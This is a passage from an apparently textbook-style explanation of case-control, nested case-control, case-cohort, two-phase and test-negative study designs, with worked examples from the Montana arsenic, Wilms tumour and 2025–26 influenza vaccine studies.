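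|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | Anyone still healthy after ten years | 600 to 800 people | 2.67 | Odds ratio in the cohort |
| Case-base | Anyone in the cohort at the start | 1,000 to 1,000 people | 2.00 | Risk ratio |
| Density | Anyone still healthy at the time, throughout follow-up | 7,830 to 8,963 person-years | 2.29 | Rate ratio |

The person-years in the table are based on a constant rate of disease in each group. If 60% of the exposed are still healthy after ten years, their rate is −log(0.6)/10, or 5.1 cases per 100 person-years. If 80% of the unexposed are still healthy, their rate is −log(0.8)/10, or 2.2 per 100 person-years. Dividing the 400 exposed cases and 200 unexposed cases by their group's rate gives the person-years.

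The results follow from the same cancellation that Cornfield used. Call the exposed and unexposed cases A and B, and the exposed and unexposed non-cases C and D, and let g be the fraction that the researchers sample. Labrecque, Hunink and colleagues (2020), in *Do Case-Control Studies Always Estimate Odds Ratios?*, show that sampling from everyone at the start gives

(A/B) / [g(A + C) / g(B + D)] = [A/(A + C)] / [B/(B + D)]

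which is the risk ratio. If the exposed and unexposed contribute person-time T₁ and T₀, sampling from person-time gives

(A/B) / (gT₁/gT₀) = (A/T₁) / (B/T₀)

which is the rate ratio. Neither equation needs the disease to be rare. In the example 30% of the cohort falls ill, and the study still recovers a risk ratio of exactly 2, apart from chance. About 30% of the controls drawn at the start will later become cases, and they have to count in both groups.

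The choice matters less as the disease becomes rarer:

| Cases per 1,000 exposed and per 1,000 unexposed | Cumulative | Density | Case-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 and 200 | 2.67 | 2.29 | 2.00 |
| 40 and 20 | 2.04 | 2.02 | 2.00 |
| 4 and 2 | 2.004 | 2.002 | 2.000 |

Researchers who use density sampling usually draw one or more controls each time a case occurs. At the start of the example, equal numbers of exposed and unexposed people are at risk, and the next case is 2.29 times as likely to be exposed as unexposed. By the end, 600 exposed and 800 unexposed people remain, and the odds that the next case is exposed have fallen to 2.29 × 600/800, or 1.72. Comparing each case with the people at risk when it occurs gives a ratio of 2.29 throughout.

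Controls therefore have to be healthy only when selected, even if they fall ill later. If researchers exclude people who later fall ill, every control, even for the earliest cases, comes from the 600 exposed and 800 unexposed people who stay healthy for all ten years, and the odds ratio rises from 2.29 to 2.67.

### What published studies estimate

Many case-control studies draw on the changing population of a city or region, where people have no common start or end of follow-up. If researchers choose each control when a case occurs, the odds ratio still estimates the rate ratio. If they choose all the controls on one date, the odds ratio estimates the rate ratio only if the share of people exposed stays constant while the cases accumulate.

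Suppose a drug has no effect on a disease, and its use rises steadily from 10% to 30% of a population over five years. On average 20% of the cases are users. If all the controls come from the last month, 30% of them are users, and the odds ratio is (0.2/0.8)/(0.3/0.7), or 0.58. The drug appears to protect against the disease, however rare the disease is.

Knol, Vandenbroucke and colleagues (2008), in *What Do Case-Control Studies Estimate?*, worked out what the odds ratio estimated in 150 studies from leading medical and epidemiological journals. Of these, 125 used newly diagnosed cases, and only 23 of those sampled from a fixed cohort. The odds ratio could be read as a rate ratio in 105 studies, 48 of them without further assumptions and 57 only if exposure in the population was stable. In 16 studies, the odds ratio approximated a risk ratio only if the disease was rare.

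The 150 studies seldom discussed any of this. Four mentioned the rare-disease assumption, though none of them needed it. Of the 57 that needed to assume stable exposure, none mentioned it, although at least 13 had collected cases for more than five years, long enough for the use of a drug to change a great deal. Textbooks may partly explain this, since 16 of the 26 that Knol and colleagues consulted gave either no assumption or only the rare-disease one. The counts involve some judgement, because the two reviewers initially agreed on the sampling design in only 71% of the studies.

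Labrecque and colleagues later found that 19 of 20 highly cited studies reported an odds ratio, although only four had a design that estimates one. They argue that researchers must call the result a risk ratio or a rate ratio if that is what the design estimates. *Understanding and reporting odds ratios as rate-ratio estimates in case-control studies* instead recommends that authors state the assumptions that connect their odds ratio to a rate ratio. The name makes little difference when the disease is rare, but a reader who mistakes the example's odds ratio of 2.67 for a risk ratio will think the exposure much more harmful than it is.

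### The nested case-control study

A nested case-control study applies density sampling to a cohort. The researchers find the risk set for each case and draw a few controls from it at random. The analysis usually relies on the Cox model, in which a person whose exposure at age t is x has the rate

λ₀(t) × e^(βx)

Here λ₀(t) is the baseline rate at age t, meaning the rate for someone with no exposure, and it can vary with age in any way. If one member of a risk set dies, the probability that it is the man who actually died is his rate divided by the sum of the rates of everyone in the set. The baseline rate cancels, which leaves the same expression as the conditional likelihood in the Singapore study, with each risk set acting as a matched set. Multiplying these probabilities over all the cases gives the partial likelihood. A nested study sums the rates of only the case and the sampled controls,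 instead of everyone at risk as in a full cohort analysis.

Each control's exposure must be counted only up to the age of the case. If a man has worked five years in an area of heavy exposure by the age at which he serves as a control, x is 5, even if he later works there for another ten. *Nested case–control sampling without replacement* notes that one person can be a control several times and later become a case.

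Breslow and Day fitted the same model to the Montana deaths up to 1963 with the full risk sets and with samples of 20, 10 and 5 controls from each. Their slopes convert to these rate ratios:

| Controls per risk set | Ten years of moderate exposure | Ten years of heavy exposure | 95% interval for heavy exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.25 | 1.82 | 1.41 to 2.35 |
| 20 | 1.23 | 1.99 | 1.46 to 2.73 |
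| 10 | 1.34 | 2.10 | 1.47 to 2.98 |
| 5 | 1.42 | 2.34 | 1.49 to 3.67 |

All four analyses link arsenic to respiratory cancer, but with five controls per set, the standard error for heavy exposure is 77% larger than with everyone included. Some risk sets contained more than one death, so five controls per set amount to only 3.2 per death. Even at that ratio, the m/(m + 1) rule, which assumes that exposure has no effect, predicts an increase of only 15%. For birthplace, which was also in the model, the standard error is 25% larger.

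The steady rise in the ratio from 1.82 to 2.34 may be partly chance. Breslow and Day drew the samples of 10 and 5 from the same 20 controls, so an unusual draw would affect all three. They concluded that 20 controls per case was not excessive for coming close to the full cohort's results. With the deaths up to 1977 included, five controls raised the standard errors by a smaller 23% to 32%.

They also used as controls all the men in each risk set who had died of other causes, and the ratio for heavy exposure fell from 1.82 to 1.70. Heavy arsenic exposure may also have raised mortality from other diseases, which would make these men unsuitable controls for the same reason as the digestive patients in the coffee study. However, the difference between the ratios is small compared with its uncertainty.

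Even the full cohort analysis up to 1963 ignored when each man was hired, a flaw that more controls could not fix. Men hired before 1925 had about twice the rate of respiratory cancer of those hired later. An analysis up to 1977 that adjusted for date of hire estimated a ratio of 1.5 for ten years of heavy exposure (interval 1.2 to 1.8).

### Absolute risk from the sampled risk sets

Researchers running a nested case-control study know how many people each risk set contains, so they can estimate absolute risk without the outside disease rate that an ordinary case-control study needs, as the Gail model did.

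With data on everyone, each case raises the cumulative baseline rate by 1 divided by the sum of the relative rates in its risk set. At the first case in the invented cohort, that sum is 1,000 × 2.29 + 1,000, or about 3,289, so the case adds 0.000304. Over ten years, the 600 cases raise the cumulative baseline rate to about 0.223. An unexposed person's risk is therefore 1 − e^(−0.223), or 20%. For an exposed person, the cumulative rate is 2.29 times as large, and the risk is 40%.

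A nested study has to estimate the sum, and the obvious way is to multiply the size of the risk set by the average relative rate among the controls. That estimate is correct on average, but its reciprocal is too large on average. With one control, the average relative rate is either 2.29 or 1, so the first case adds either 0.000218 or 0.0005. The mean of these is 0.000359, which is 18% too high. The excess is about 3% with five controls and about 0.2% with 100.

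Ørnulf Borgan and Bryan Langholz developed an estimator that avoids this bias by including the case in the average. Cases are more likely than controls to be exposed, and this exactly offsets the error. With one control per case, both people are exposed in 35% of pairs, only one in 50%, and neither in 15%. The corresponding averages are 2.29, 1.64 and 1, and the mean amount added is 0.000304, the same as in the full cohort. This holds for any number of controls if the rate ratio is known, although the estimates still vary more from sample to sample when there are few controls.

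Breslow and Day had earlier tested two other corrections on the Montana data. They estimated how the ratio of the men's death rate from respiratory cancer to that of American white men of the same age changed with years since hire. With five controls per risk set, one correction gave ratios that were too high, and the other gave ratios that were too low for the first 20 to 30 years. Both worked with 20 controls, or with five if the researchers pooled neighbouring risk sets. Five controls probably did so much worse here than in the invented cohort because men hired equally long ago could differ greatly in age, and therefore in their expected death rates.

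The full-cohort curve that the samples reproduced was misleading. It rose sharply about 30 years after hiring, which looked like a delay between exposure and cancer. But the men hired before 1925 had higher rates, and because follow-up began only in 1938, they were observed mostly 25 years or more after hiring. The rise disappeared after adjustment for date of hire, birthplace and arsenic exposure.

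### The case-cohort study

In a nested study, each control is compared with one case, or with the few cases in one risk set, even though someone healthy at 50 could also be compared with cases at 45 or 55. *Design and analysis issues in gene and environment studies* gives this as one reason Ross Prentice proposed the case-cohort design in 1986. The other was that researchers running a prevention trial often want measurements from a sample of participants during the trial, but in a nested study they cannot choose controls until cases occur.

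The researchers draw a random sample of the cohort, called the subcohort, at the start and later add every case that occurs outside it. According to *Which patients to sample in clinical cohort studies*, the subcohort is usually about as large as the group of cases. *A Regression-Based Method for Estimating Risks and Relative Risks in Case-Base Studies* credits Kupper and colleagues with the earlier idea of sampling from everyone regardless of disease. Prentice's version also uses the time of each case, and compares the case with the subcohort members still at risk at that time.

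The CHAIN study of acutely ill children in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia shows how the weighting works. According to *The Childhood Acute Illness and Nutrition (CHAIN) network nested case-cohort study protocol*, the researchers drew a 24% subcohort, in which 658 children survived and 109 died. They then added the other 241 children who died, so deaths make up 35% of the sample. Each death counts once, because the sample includes all of them, and each survivor counts 1/0.24, or 4.2, times. The weighted sample has about 2,740 survivors and 350 deaths, so the estimated risk of death is 11%.

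Because the researchers know the sampling fraction, they can calculate any measure. A 10% subcohort from the invented cohort would contain about 60 exposed and 80 unexposed people who stay healthy. Multiplying by 10 restores the original counts of 600 and 800. Together with the cases, these give the risks of 40% and 20%, the risk ratio and the odds ratio. Without this weighting, the sample would give a risk ratio of 1.22 instead of 2.

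### Choosing between the two designs

For a single disease, neither design has a clear advantage in precision. *Estimating time-varying exposure-outcome associations using case-control data* used simulations to compare a case-cohort analysis with several logistic regressions that divided the follow-up into periods and drew controls for each. The case-cohort analysis was about as precise as the best regression, which used the same controls in more than one period. Changing the definition of who could be a control reduced efficiency by around 20%, and using each control in only one period also reduced it substantially. These regressions were not matched nested studies, so the figures are only indirect evidence, but they support Prentice's point about wasted controls.

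The case-cohort design has a larger advantage when researchers want to study several diseases. Suppose there are three diseases with 200 cases each and a budget for 1,200 laboratory tests. Testing the cases leaves 600 tests for controls. A nested study can test 200 controls for each disease, or one per case. A case-cohort study can use the same subcohort of 600 for all three diseases, which gives three controls per case. By the m/(m + 1) rule, efficiency rises from 50% to 75%.

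*Smoking During Pregnancy Increases Risks of Various Obstetric Complications*, a Japanese study, used one subcohort for 11 complications of pregnancy, where a nested design would have needed 11 control groups. A single control group of women with none of the 11 complications would have included too few women with risk factors, because the complications share many of them.

A subcohort can run short of people late in follow-up. A 10% sample of the Montana risk sets would contain about 88 men at age 40 but only one or two at 84. A nested study with 20 controls per set would use all 17 men available at 84.

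The nested design also suits studies that use stored samples. Rundle, Vineis and Ahsan, in *Design Options for Molecular Epidemiology Research within Cohort Studies*, point out that differences between laboratory batches, changes during long storage, and damage from repeated freezing and thawing complicate the measurement of substances in stored blood. In a nested study, the laboratory can test each case in the same batch as its controls, using samples of the same age. If a batch adds a constant δ to every reading, it multiplies the modelled rate for everyone in the risk set by e^(βδ), which cancels from the partial likelihood.

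In a case-cohort study, the laboratory may test the subcohort years before the later cases. If the test changes in the meantime, the change would look like a difference between sick and healthy people. Waiting to test everyone together, in mixed batches, avoids this problem but means going without early measurements. Reusing the subcohort to study other diseases may also mean thawing its samples more often than those of the cases.

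### How uncertain is a case-cohort estimate?

Weights make the standard error harder to calculate. In the 10% case-cohort sample from the invented cohort, the variance of the log odds ratio is about 1/400 + 1/200 + 1/60 + 1/80, which gives a standard error of 0.19. Software that counts each person with a weight of 10 as ten people replaces the 60 and 80 with 600 and 800 and reports 0.10. The confidence interval is then about half as wide as it should be.

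Researchers often instead use a "robust" variance, which William Barlow proposed for case-cohort studies in 1994. It takes each person's influence, which is roughly how much the estimate would change if that person were left out, and adds up the squares of the weighted influences. For the sample above, it gives the correct 0.19.

The robust formula can overstate the standard error if the researchers draw a fixed number of people from each of several strata. In an extreme case, they might draw exactly 60 of the 600 exposed non-cases and 80 of the 800 unexposed ones. Every possible sample then has weighted counts of 600 and 800, so the sampling adds no uncertainty and the true standard error is 0.10. The robust formula still gives 0.19, because it treats each person's selection as independent. In practice, researchers stratify on a characteristic that is only correlated with the exposure, so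 the overstatement is usually smaller.

*Variance estimation for generalized linear regression with binary outcome* (Etiévant, 2026) gives a formula that handles both situations. The formula adds the uncertainty that would remain if the researchers had measured the whole cohort to the uncertainty from measuring only part of it. The second component accounts for the fixed number drawn from each stratum. The formula works for logistic regression and for a similar model that estimates risk ratios directly, and it uses the output of standard software.

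The main alternative is a bootstrap method that Hisashi Noma proposed in 2024, which estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. Noma's software handles only unweighted logistic regression and does not account for strata. In simulated cohorts of 5,000 people, Etiévant found the new formula more reliable and much faster than the bootstrap. The formula also covers studies of common outcomes, such as death in a cohort of older people, where measuring every case would cost too much. Researchers then sample the cases too, so the sampled cases receive weights above 1 and contribute to the second component.

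## Wilms tumour: allocating expensive expert diagnoses

Nested case-control and case-cohort studies save money by measuring an expensive exposure on only part of a cohort. The records often already contain a cheaper, less accurate version of that exposure for everyone, and researchers can use it to decide whom to measure. In the first phase of this two-phase design, they collect the outcome and the cheap information on the whole cohort. In the second phase, they use those data to choose a subsample and collect the expensive information on it.

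Statisticians often test such designs on data from the US National Wilms Tumor Study. Wilms tumour is a rare kidney cancer of young children. Treatment cures most of them, but relapse is much more likely if the tumour has "unfavourable histology", which pathologists judge from its appearance under the microscope. A pathologist at the child's own hospital read each tumour first, then an expert at a central laboratory read it again. The central reading was slow and expensive, but the study obtained it for every child. Statisticians can therefore pretend that only some children had a central reading, and compare the resulting estimates with those from the full data.

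### Two readings of every tumour

Breslow, Lumley and Wellner (2012), in *Inference on Hazard Ratios and Survival Probabilities from Two-Phase Stratified Samples*, describe 3,915 children from 1980 to 1994. In 669 of them, the cancer relapsed or progressed, or the treatment was fatal. Local pathologists missed 115 (26%) of the 439 tumours that the central laboratory classed as unfavourable, and wrongly classed 58 (2%) of the 3,476 favourable ones as unfavourable.

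Lee, Scott and Wild, in *Efficient estimation in multi-phase case-control studies*, use a narrower outcome, relapse within three years, which 603 of the same children had. Combining their counts with the two sets of readings gives this table:

| Local reading | Central reading | Children | Relapsed within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Favourable | 3,418 | 412 (12%) |
| Favourable | Unfavourable | 115 | 38 (33%) |
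| Unfavourable | Favourable | 58 | 7 (12%) |
| Unfavourable | Unfavourable | 324 | 146 (45%) |

The central reading predicts relapse better than the local one. The 58 children whose tumours only the local pathologist read as unfavourable relapsed no more often than children with two favourable readings. The odds ratio for relapse is 5.3 with the central reading and 4.6 with the local one.

In a British trial reported in *The treatment of Wilms' tumour* (2000), central and local readings of histology agreed in 366 of 381 patients (96%), the same rate as in the American data. Central review is still used. The American version, which also covers staging and scans, changes the initial risk group of about 20% of patients, according to *Multidisciplinary Treatment Strategies for Wilms Tumor*.

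A researcher who can afford central readings for only some tumours has to choose a validation subsample that includes some units with every value of the initial label. Checking only the tumours that the local pathologist called unfavourable would find the 58 false alarms but none of the 115 unfavourable tumours that the pathologist missed. The same requirement applies when human reviewers check a model judge's verdicts.

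### An invented factory study

The statistician Jerzy Neyman described two-phase sampling for surveys in 1938. According to Lee and colleagues, White introduced it to epidemiology in 1982 as a way to adjust for a confounder that the original study had not measured. Take an invented study of 500 cases and 500 controls, some of whom worked at a certain factory:

| | Factory, smokers | Factory, non-smokers | Others, smokers | Others, non-smokers |
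|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 120 | 20 | 210 | 150 |
| All controls | 40 | 20 | 140 | 300 |
| Cases interviewed | 120 | 20 | 105 | 75 |
| Controls interviewed | 40 | 20 | 28 | 60 |

Phase one covers only disease and workplace. It gives an odds ratio for factory work of (140 × 440)/(360 × 60), or 2.9. Part of this association is due to smoking, which the researchers can learn about only through interviews. The odds ratio is 2 among smokers and also 2 among non-smokers.

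To save money, the researchers interview all the factory workers, half of the other cases and a fifth of the other controls, which takes 468 interviews instead of 1,000. If they ignore the sampling in their analysis, the odds ratio among smokers is (120 × 28)/(105 × 40), or 0.8, and it is also 0.8 among non-smokers. Factory work therefore appears to protect against the disease, although the true odds ratio is 2.

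Weighting corrects this by counting each of the other cases twice and each of the other controls five times, which restores the original counts. Alternatively, the researcher can add a known constant, called a stratum offset, to the log-odds of everyone in a stratum before fitting the regression. Sampling added log(0.5/0.2), or 0.92, to the log-odds of people outside the factory and nothing to those of factory workers. Including these offsets in the model brings the slope for factory work back from log(0.8) to log(2). The odds ratio for smoking is 3 with or without the correction, because the researchers did not use smoking to choose whom to interview.

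Breslow and Cain extended the method in 1988 to logistic regression with any number of covariates. *Logistic regression analysis and efficient design for two-stage studies* (Cain and Breslow, 1988) demonstrates it on 8,096 coronary bypass patients, among whom women died more often than men. Cain and Breslow sampled 50 patients from each combination of sex and survival and adjusted for disease severity. Ordinary logistic regression on this sample gave a slope of −0.06 for female sex. Adding the correction, log[(58 × 6,666)/(144 × 1,228)] = 0.78, raised it to 0.72, close to the 0.63 from the full data.

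The correction also reduced the standard error from 0.30 to 0.19, although only 200 patients had covariates. The full data gave 0.17. The ordinary variance includes 1/50 for each of the four groups, which doesn't use the known sex and survival of the other 7,896 patients. The corrected variance replaces each 1/50 with one over the group's full size.

### Where to spend the readings

Suppose a researcher can afford n central readings and has sorted the children into cells by relapse and local reading. Cell k contains Nₖ children, of whom nₖ will get a central reading. Each child's contribution to the estimate is the influence that Barlow's robust variance also uses. If σₖ is the standard deviation of these contributions within cell k, then reading only some of the tumours adds this much to the variance of a weighted estimate:

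Σ Nₖ²σₖ² (1/nₖ − 1/Nₖ)

One more reading in cell k lowers this by about (Nₖσₖ/nₖ)². If that saving is larger in one cell than in another, the researcher can do better by moving a reading from the second cell to the first. At the best allocation the savings are therefore equal, so Nₖσₖ/nₖ is the same in every cell and

nₖ = n × Nₖσₖ / ΣNσ

Each cell gets readings in proportion to its size times its standard deviation. If this gives a cell more readings than it has children, the researcher includes every child in that cell and reallocates the leftover readings to the other cells. By the same reasoning, if readings cost c times as much in one cell, the researcher divides that cell's share by √c.

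Neyman derived the rule in 1934 for estimating survey totals. It gives fractional sample sizes, which have to be rounded. *Optimal multi-wave sampling for regression modelling in two-phase designs* (Chen and Lumley, 2020) uses an exact whole-number version, equivalent to the method for dividing seats in the US House of Representatives among the states.

For the log odds ratio between central reading and relapse, the rule's σ can be calculated from the full counts. Of the children who relapsed, 184 had unfavourable central readings and 419 had favourable ones. Changing one of these readings from favourable to unfavourable raises the log odds ratio by about 1/184 + 1/419, or 0.0078. Of the children who did not relapse, 255 had unfavourable readings and 3,057 had favourable ones, so the same change lowers it by about 1/255 + 1/3,057, or 0.0042. If a share p of a cell has unfavourable central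 readings, σ is the size of the change for that cell, 0.0078 or 0.0042, multiplied by √(p(1 − p)). The largest cell has 3,083 children, none of whom relapsed, and its p is 2.5%. Its σ is therefore 0.0042 × 0.156, or 0.00066, and multiplying this by the number of children gives 2.04.

The table compares three ways of allocating 600 readings. The random sample shows expected numbers.

| Relapse, local reading | Children | Unfavourable central reading | Nσ | Simple random | Equal | Optimal |
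|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No, favourable | 3,083 | 2.5% | 2.04 | 472 | 150 | 333 |
| No, unfavourable | 229 | 78% | 0.40 | 35 | 150 | 66 |
| Yes, favourable | 450 | 8.4% | 0.98 | 69 | 150 | 160 |
| Yes, unfavourable | 153 | 95% | 0.25 | 23 | 150 | 41 |
| Standard error of log odds ratio | | | | 0.194 | 0.208 | 0.173 |

With all 3,915 readings, the standard error would be 0.110. The figure for the random sample assumes that the researcher weights each cell back to its known size. Analysing the 600 children without using phase one would give a standard error of 0.281.

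The optimal design would need only about 450 readings to match the random sample, and about 380 to match the equal allocation. Equal allocation does badly because the 150 readings in the largest cell would include only about four unfavourable tumours, each representing 21 children.

Chen and Lumley (2021), in *Optimal sampling for design-based estimators of regression models*, did a fuller version of this exercise. They used the 669 events as the outcome, allowed 1,338 readings, and included age, stage and tumour diameter in the model. Their optimal allocation gave the four cells 55%, 11%, 26% and 8% of the readings, almost the same shares as in the table. The error due to reading only a subsample was 0.083, compared with 0.103 for simple random sampling. It was 0.089 for a common-sense design that read every tumour in the children with events and, for each local reading, an equal number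 from the other children.

The best allocation depends on what is being estimated. If the aim is to estimate how many tumours are truly unfavourable, σ is √(p(1 − p)), and the 600 readings should be split 394, 78, 102 and 26. An allocation that is ideal for one quantity can be poor for another, which is one reason Cain and Breslow recommend equal numbers in each cell. In their calculations, equal numbers were 1.4 to 6.5 times as efficient as sampling on the outcome alone for estimating an interaction between the exposure and a covariate, though usually somewhat less efficient for the covariate itself. Breslow and Chatterjee (1999), in *Design and Analysis of Two-Phase Studies with Binary Outcome*, also favour roughly equal numbers after working with the Wilms data. They compared equal numbers with designs that stratify on only the outcome or only the covariates, so their recommendation does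 not conflict with the table above.

### Weights, calibrated weights and maximum likelihood

Plain weighting uses phase one only to calculate sampling fractions. Calibration, or generalised raking, uses it again to adjust the weights so that the weighted sample reproduces known totals. For example, 1,379 of the 3,915 children had stage III or IV tumours, which had spread further. If the weighted sample implied only 1,300, calibrating on stage would multiply these children's weights by 1.06 and everyone else's by 0.97. With many totals to match, software looks for weights that match them all while changing the original weights as little as possible.

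Lumley (2024), in *Two-phase designs in epidemiology*, shows what this can and cannot improve, using a version of the data with 4,088 children. The phase-two sample consists of all relapses, all children with an unfavourable local reading and 20% of the rest. Calibration matches the number of children at each stage within each combination of relapse and local reading. The slopes are as follows, with standard errors in brackets:

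| Covariate | Full data | Weighted | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage II, against stage I | 0.77 | 0.55 (0.20) | 0.78 (0.15) |
| Stage III, against stage I | 0.77 | 0.48 (0.20) | 0.80 (0.15) |
| Stage IV, against stage I | 1.05 | 1.00 (0.26) | 1.07 (0.18) |
| Unfavourable central reading | 1.31 | 1.35 (0.31) | 1.46 (0.32) |

The model has interactions, so the first three rows apply to favourable tumours and the last to stage I. Calibration brings the stage slopes much closer to the full-data estimates because the researcher knows every child's stage. It does not improve the estimate for the central reading, since stage gives little information about that reading.

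Improving that slope requires a phase-one variable that predicts each child's contribution to it. To construct one, researchers can use the subsample to model the central reading from the local reading and other records, fill in a prediction for every child, and fit the outcome model to the completed data. They then calibrate the weights on each child's approximate contribution to that fit. Wrong predictions don't bias the final estimate in large samples, because they only adjust the weights. In Chen and Lumley's simulations with 1,338 readings, this method reduced the error from 0.103 to 0.098 under simple random sampling, and from 0.083 to 0.081 under the optimal design. The gains are small, probably because weighting by cell had already used most of the information in the local reading.

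Harada and Taguri (2025), in *Efficient estimation of weighted treatment effects under two-phase sampling*, apply a similar idea to estimating treatment effects when some confounders are expensive to measure. They find that using phase-one information can substantially improve precision in some settings where sampling depends on the outcome.

Maximum likelihood uses the model to get more information from the data. The semiparametric version includes the children without a central reading by averaging over the readings they might have had, without assuming how the covariates are distributed. Lee and colleagues show that this is equivalent to fitting the stratum offsets as unknown intercepts while pulling them towards the values that the sampling fractions imply. Fixing the offsets at those values, as in the factory example, is usually almost as precise.

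Breslow and Chatterjee report that maximum likelihood can be substantially more efficient than weighting. In the four-cell example, with 150 readings per cell, the standard error is likewise smaller with fixed offsets (0.134) than with weights (0.208). But the offset model assumes that the local reading gives no further information about relapse once the central reading is known. The full data cast some doubt on this assumption, because among children with unfavourable central readings, 45% relapsed if the local pathologist agreed and 33% if not. A difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

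The violation biases the odds ratio upwards, to about 5.9 instead of 5.3. Children with two unfavourable readings make up 74% of those with unfavourable central readings in the cohort, but 94% in the sample. Weighting restores the 74%, whereas the offset model treats these children as interchangeable with the others who have unfavourable central readings. At 600 readings, the offset model's bias and standard error together are about as large as the standard error of weighting with the optimal allocation. A larger study with the same sampling fractions would reduce the standard error but not the bias.

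In general, weighting, calibrated or not, estimates what the same model would have given in the full cohort even if the model is wrong, while maximum likelihood may then estimate something else, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Chen and Lumley cite work by Han and colleagues in which even mild errors in the model were enough to make calibrated weights more efficient than maximum likelihood.

When the model fits well, maximum likelihood can give precise estimates even from a small sample. Lee and colleagues added a third phase to the Wilms data by supposing that tumour diameter was even more expensive than the central reading. They used the central reading for all 603 children who relapsed and 1,248 others, and the diameter for only 958. Compared with the full data, a random quarter of the cohort would have doubled every standard error, while their design increased it by only 6% for histology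 and 45% for diameter.

### Sampling in waves

The allocation rule requires σ for each cell, but σ depends on central readings that the researcher has not yet collected. One solution is to collect the readings in waves, using the first wave to estimate σ in each cell and those estimates to allocate the next wave.

A small first wave can give a misleading estimate of σ. If the researcher starts with 25 readings in each of the four cells, there is a 53% chance that those from the largest cell include no unfavourable ones, because only 2.5% of central readings there are unfavourable. The estimated σ would then be zero, and the rule would send no more readings to the cell that should get more than half of them. In Chen and Lumley's 2020 simulations, some designs with a small first wave allocated in proportion to cell size were less than a tenth as efficient as the optimal design. A large first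 wave avoids this problem but leaves fewer readings for the rule to allocate. Making the first wave about half the total generally worked better.

Researchers can also start from what they already believe about the error rates and the regression slopes. The British trial's 96% agreement, for instance, would have warned them that a favourable local reading is sometimes wrong. Chen and Lumley tested this approach on the Wilms data with 720 readings and eight cells:

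| Design | Efficiency relative to the optimal design |
|---|---|
| One wave, equal numbers per cell | 0.60 |
| Two waves, the first with equal numbers per cell | 0.56 to 0.67 |
| Two waves, both guided by prior beliefs | 0.89 to 1.04 |

Figures above 1 arise by chance in the simulations and because the "optimal" design is optimal only in large samples. Most of the gain came from the prior beliefs, since a second wave alone achieved little. However, the test favoured the beliefs somewhat, because all of them were centred within half a unit of the true values on the log-odds scale. In other simulations, when the beliefs were wrong, confident ones did worse than vague ones. Chen and Lumley therefore recommend vague beliefs, and use prior beliefs only to choose the sample, not in the final analysis.

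Sampling in waves also lets researchers redraw the cells as they learn more. *Optimal two-phase sampling designs for generalized raking estimators with multiple parameters* (2025), which looks for designs that suit several estimates at once, notes that the best set of cells is one where the optimal allocation takes the same number from each. In the four-cell example, this would mean splitting the largest cell, perhaps by stage, and merging smaller ones. Updating the plan after every reading is possible in principle but rarely practical. *Optimum Allocation for Adaptive Multi-Wave Sampling in R* (2021) describes free software for multi-wave designs, which also suit studies that check error-prone health records by hand.

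If the final analysis uses calibrated weights, the ideal allocation changes slightly. Calibration removes the part of each child's contribution that phase one predicts, so σ should measure only the remainder. On the Wilms data, this refinement reduced the error only from 0.081 to 0.079, and it is hard to apply because the remainder is unknown in advance.

When the outcome is a continuous measurement, a very accurate cheap label can make the choice of design almost irrelevant. In Chen and Lumley's 2021 simulations, five allocations gave nearly identical standard errors after calibration when such a label was available. The design still mattered a great deal for a yes-or-no outcome that occurred in 5% of people. Even with a cheap label that was right 95% of the time, the standard error was 0.163 with simple random sampling and 0.103 with the optimal design, because a random sample contains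 too few cases regardless of the label's accuracy.

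## Influenza vaccines: comparing people who test positive and negative

In a test-negative study, researchers enrol people who seek care for a respiratory illness and then test them for influenza. Those who test positive are the cases, and those who test negative, who presumably have some other illness, are the controls. Researchers therefore don't know who is a case at enrolment, whereas in the Wilms tumour study they knew which children had relapsed before deciding whose tumours to re-examine. Vaccine effectiveness is one minus the odds ratio for vaccination, so an odds ratio of 0.4 means the vaccine is 60% effective.

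Influenza viruses and vaccines change from year to year, so health agencies want a new estimate of vaccine effectiveness every season, preferably before it ends. The test-negative design is cheap because, as *Designs for Vaccine Studies* points out, the patients are coming to the clinic anyway. *Influenza vaccine effectiveness from nine studies during drifted A(H3N2) subclade K predominance* covers 19 European countries in the 2025–26 season, and all nine studies used this design.

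### One season's counts

Maloney, Reeves and colleagues (2026), in *Interim Estimates of 2025–26 Seasonal Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness*, reported on three American networks of clinics and hospitals. The largest, VISION, supplied these outpatient counts:

| | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive for influenza | 4,943 | 16,858 | 21,801 |
| Negative for influenza | 27,338 | 59,400 | 86,738 |

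The odds of vaccination were 0.293 among cases and 0.460 among controls. The odds ratio was 0.64, so the vaccine was 36% effective at preventing outpatient visits for influenza. The estimate was still 36% (interval 33% to 39%) after adjusting for age, place, date of illness and other variables. Effectiveness was lower than in other recent seasons, and the main virus in circulation had drifted away from the one in the vaccine.

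Adjustment can change the estimate much more. In Suzhou, China, *Northern Hemisphere 2025/26 influenza vaccine effectiveness* reported 98 vaccinated people among 4,032 outpatient cases and 142 among 4,423 controls. Those counts give an unadjusted effectiveness of 25%, but the adjusted estimate is 48% (31% to 61%). Age probably explains much of the gap. School-aged children were more likely than the other patients both to be vaccinated (4.2% against 1.7%) and to have influenza (65% against 33%). Among these children alone, the unadjusted estimate is 40%.

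### How differences in seeking care cancel

Suppose a vaccine halves the risk of influenza from 4% to 2%, and that 100,000 people are vaccinated and 100,000 are not. In both groups, 10% catch some other respiratory infection. When ill, 60% of vaccinated people seek care, compared with 30% of unvaccinated people.

| | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Catch influenza | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Seek care and test positive | 1,200 | 1,200 |
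| Seek care for another infection and test negative | 6,000 | 3,000 |

Half the population is vaccinated, and so are half the cases. With controls from the general population, the odds ratio would be 1 and the vaccine would appear useless. With the test-negative controls, it is (1,200/1,200)/(6,000/3,000), or 0.5, the correct value. Someone who came to the clinic with a cold would probably also have come with influenza, so these controls represent the study base better than a random sample of residents would.

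In general, let N₁ be the number of vaccinated people, r₁ their risk of influenza, q₁ their risk of another infection, and s₁ the share of ill people who get tested. Let N₀, r₀, q₀ and s₀ be the same quantities for the unvaccinated. Then

odds ratio = (N₁r₁s₁ / N₀r₀s₀) / (N₁q₁s₁ / N₀q₀s₀) = (r₁/r₀) / (q₁/q₀)

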